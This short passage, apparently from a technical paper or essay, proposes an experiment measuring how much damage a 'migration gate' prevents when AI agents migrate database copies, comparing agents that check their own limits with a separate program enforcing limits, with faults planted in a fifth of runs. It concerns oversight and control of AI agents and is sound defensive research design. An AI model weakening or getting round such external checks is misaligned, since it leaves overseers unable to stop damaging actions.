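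The studies by Lin and by Ruan also measured how much computing early stopping saves, but a migration gate is valuable mostly because it prevents damage. Engineers could measure how much damage it prevents by having agents migrate copies of a database, with faults planted in a fifth of the runs. Some agents would check their own limits, and a separate program would enforce the limits for the others. The comparison should count corrupted records and good runs that were stopped, and some of the faults should appear only after the switch.
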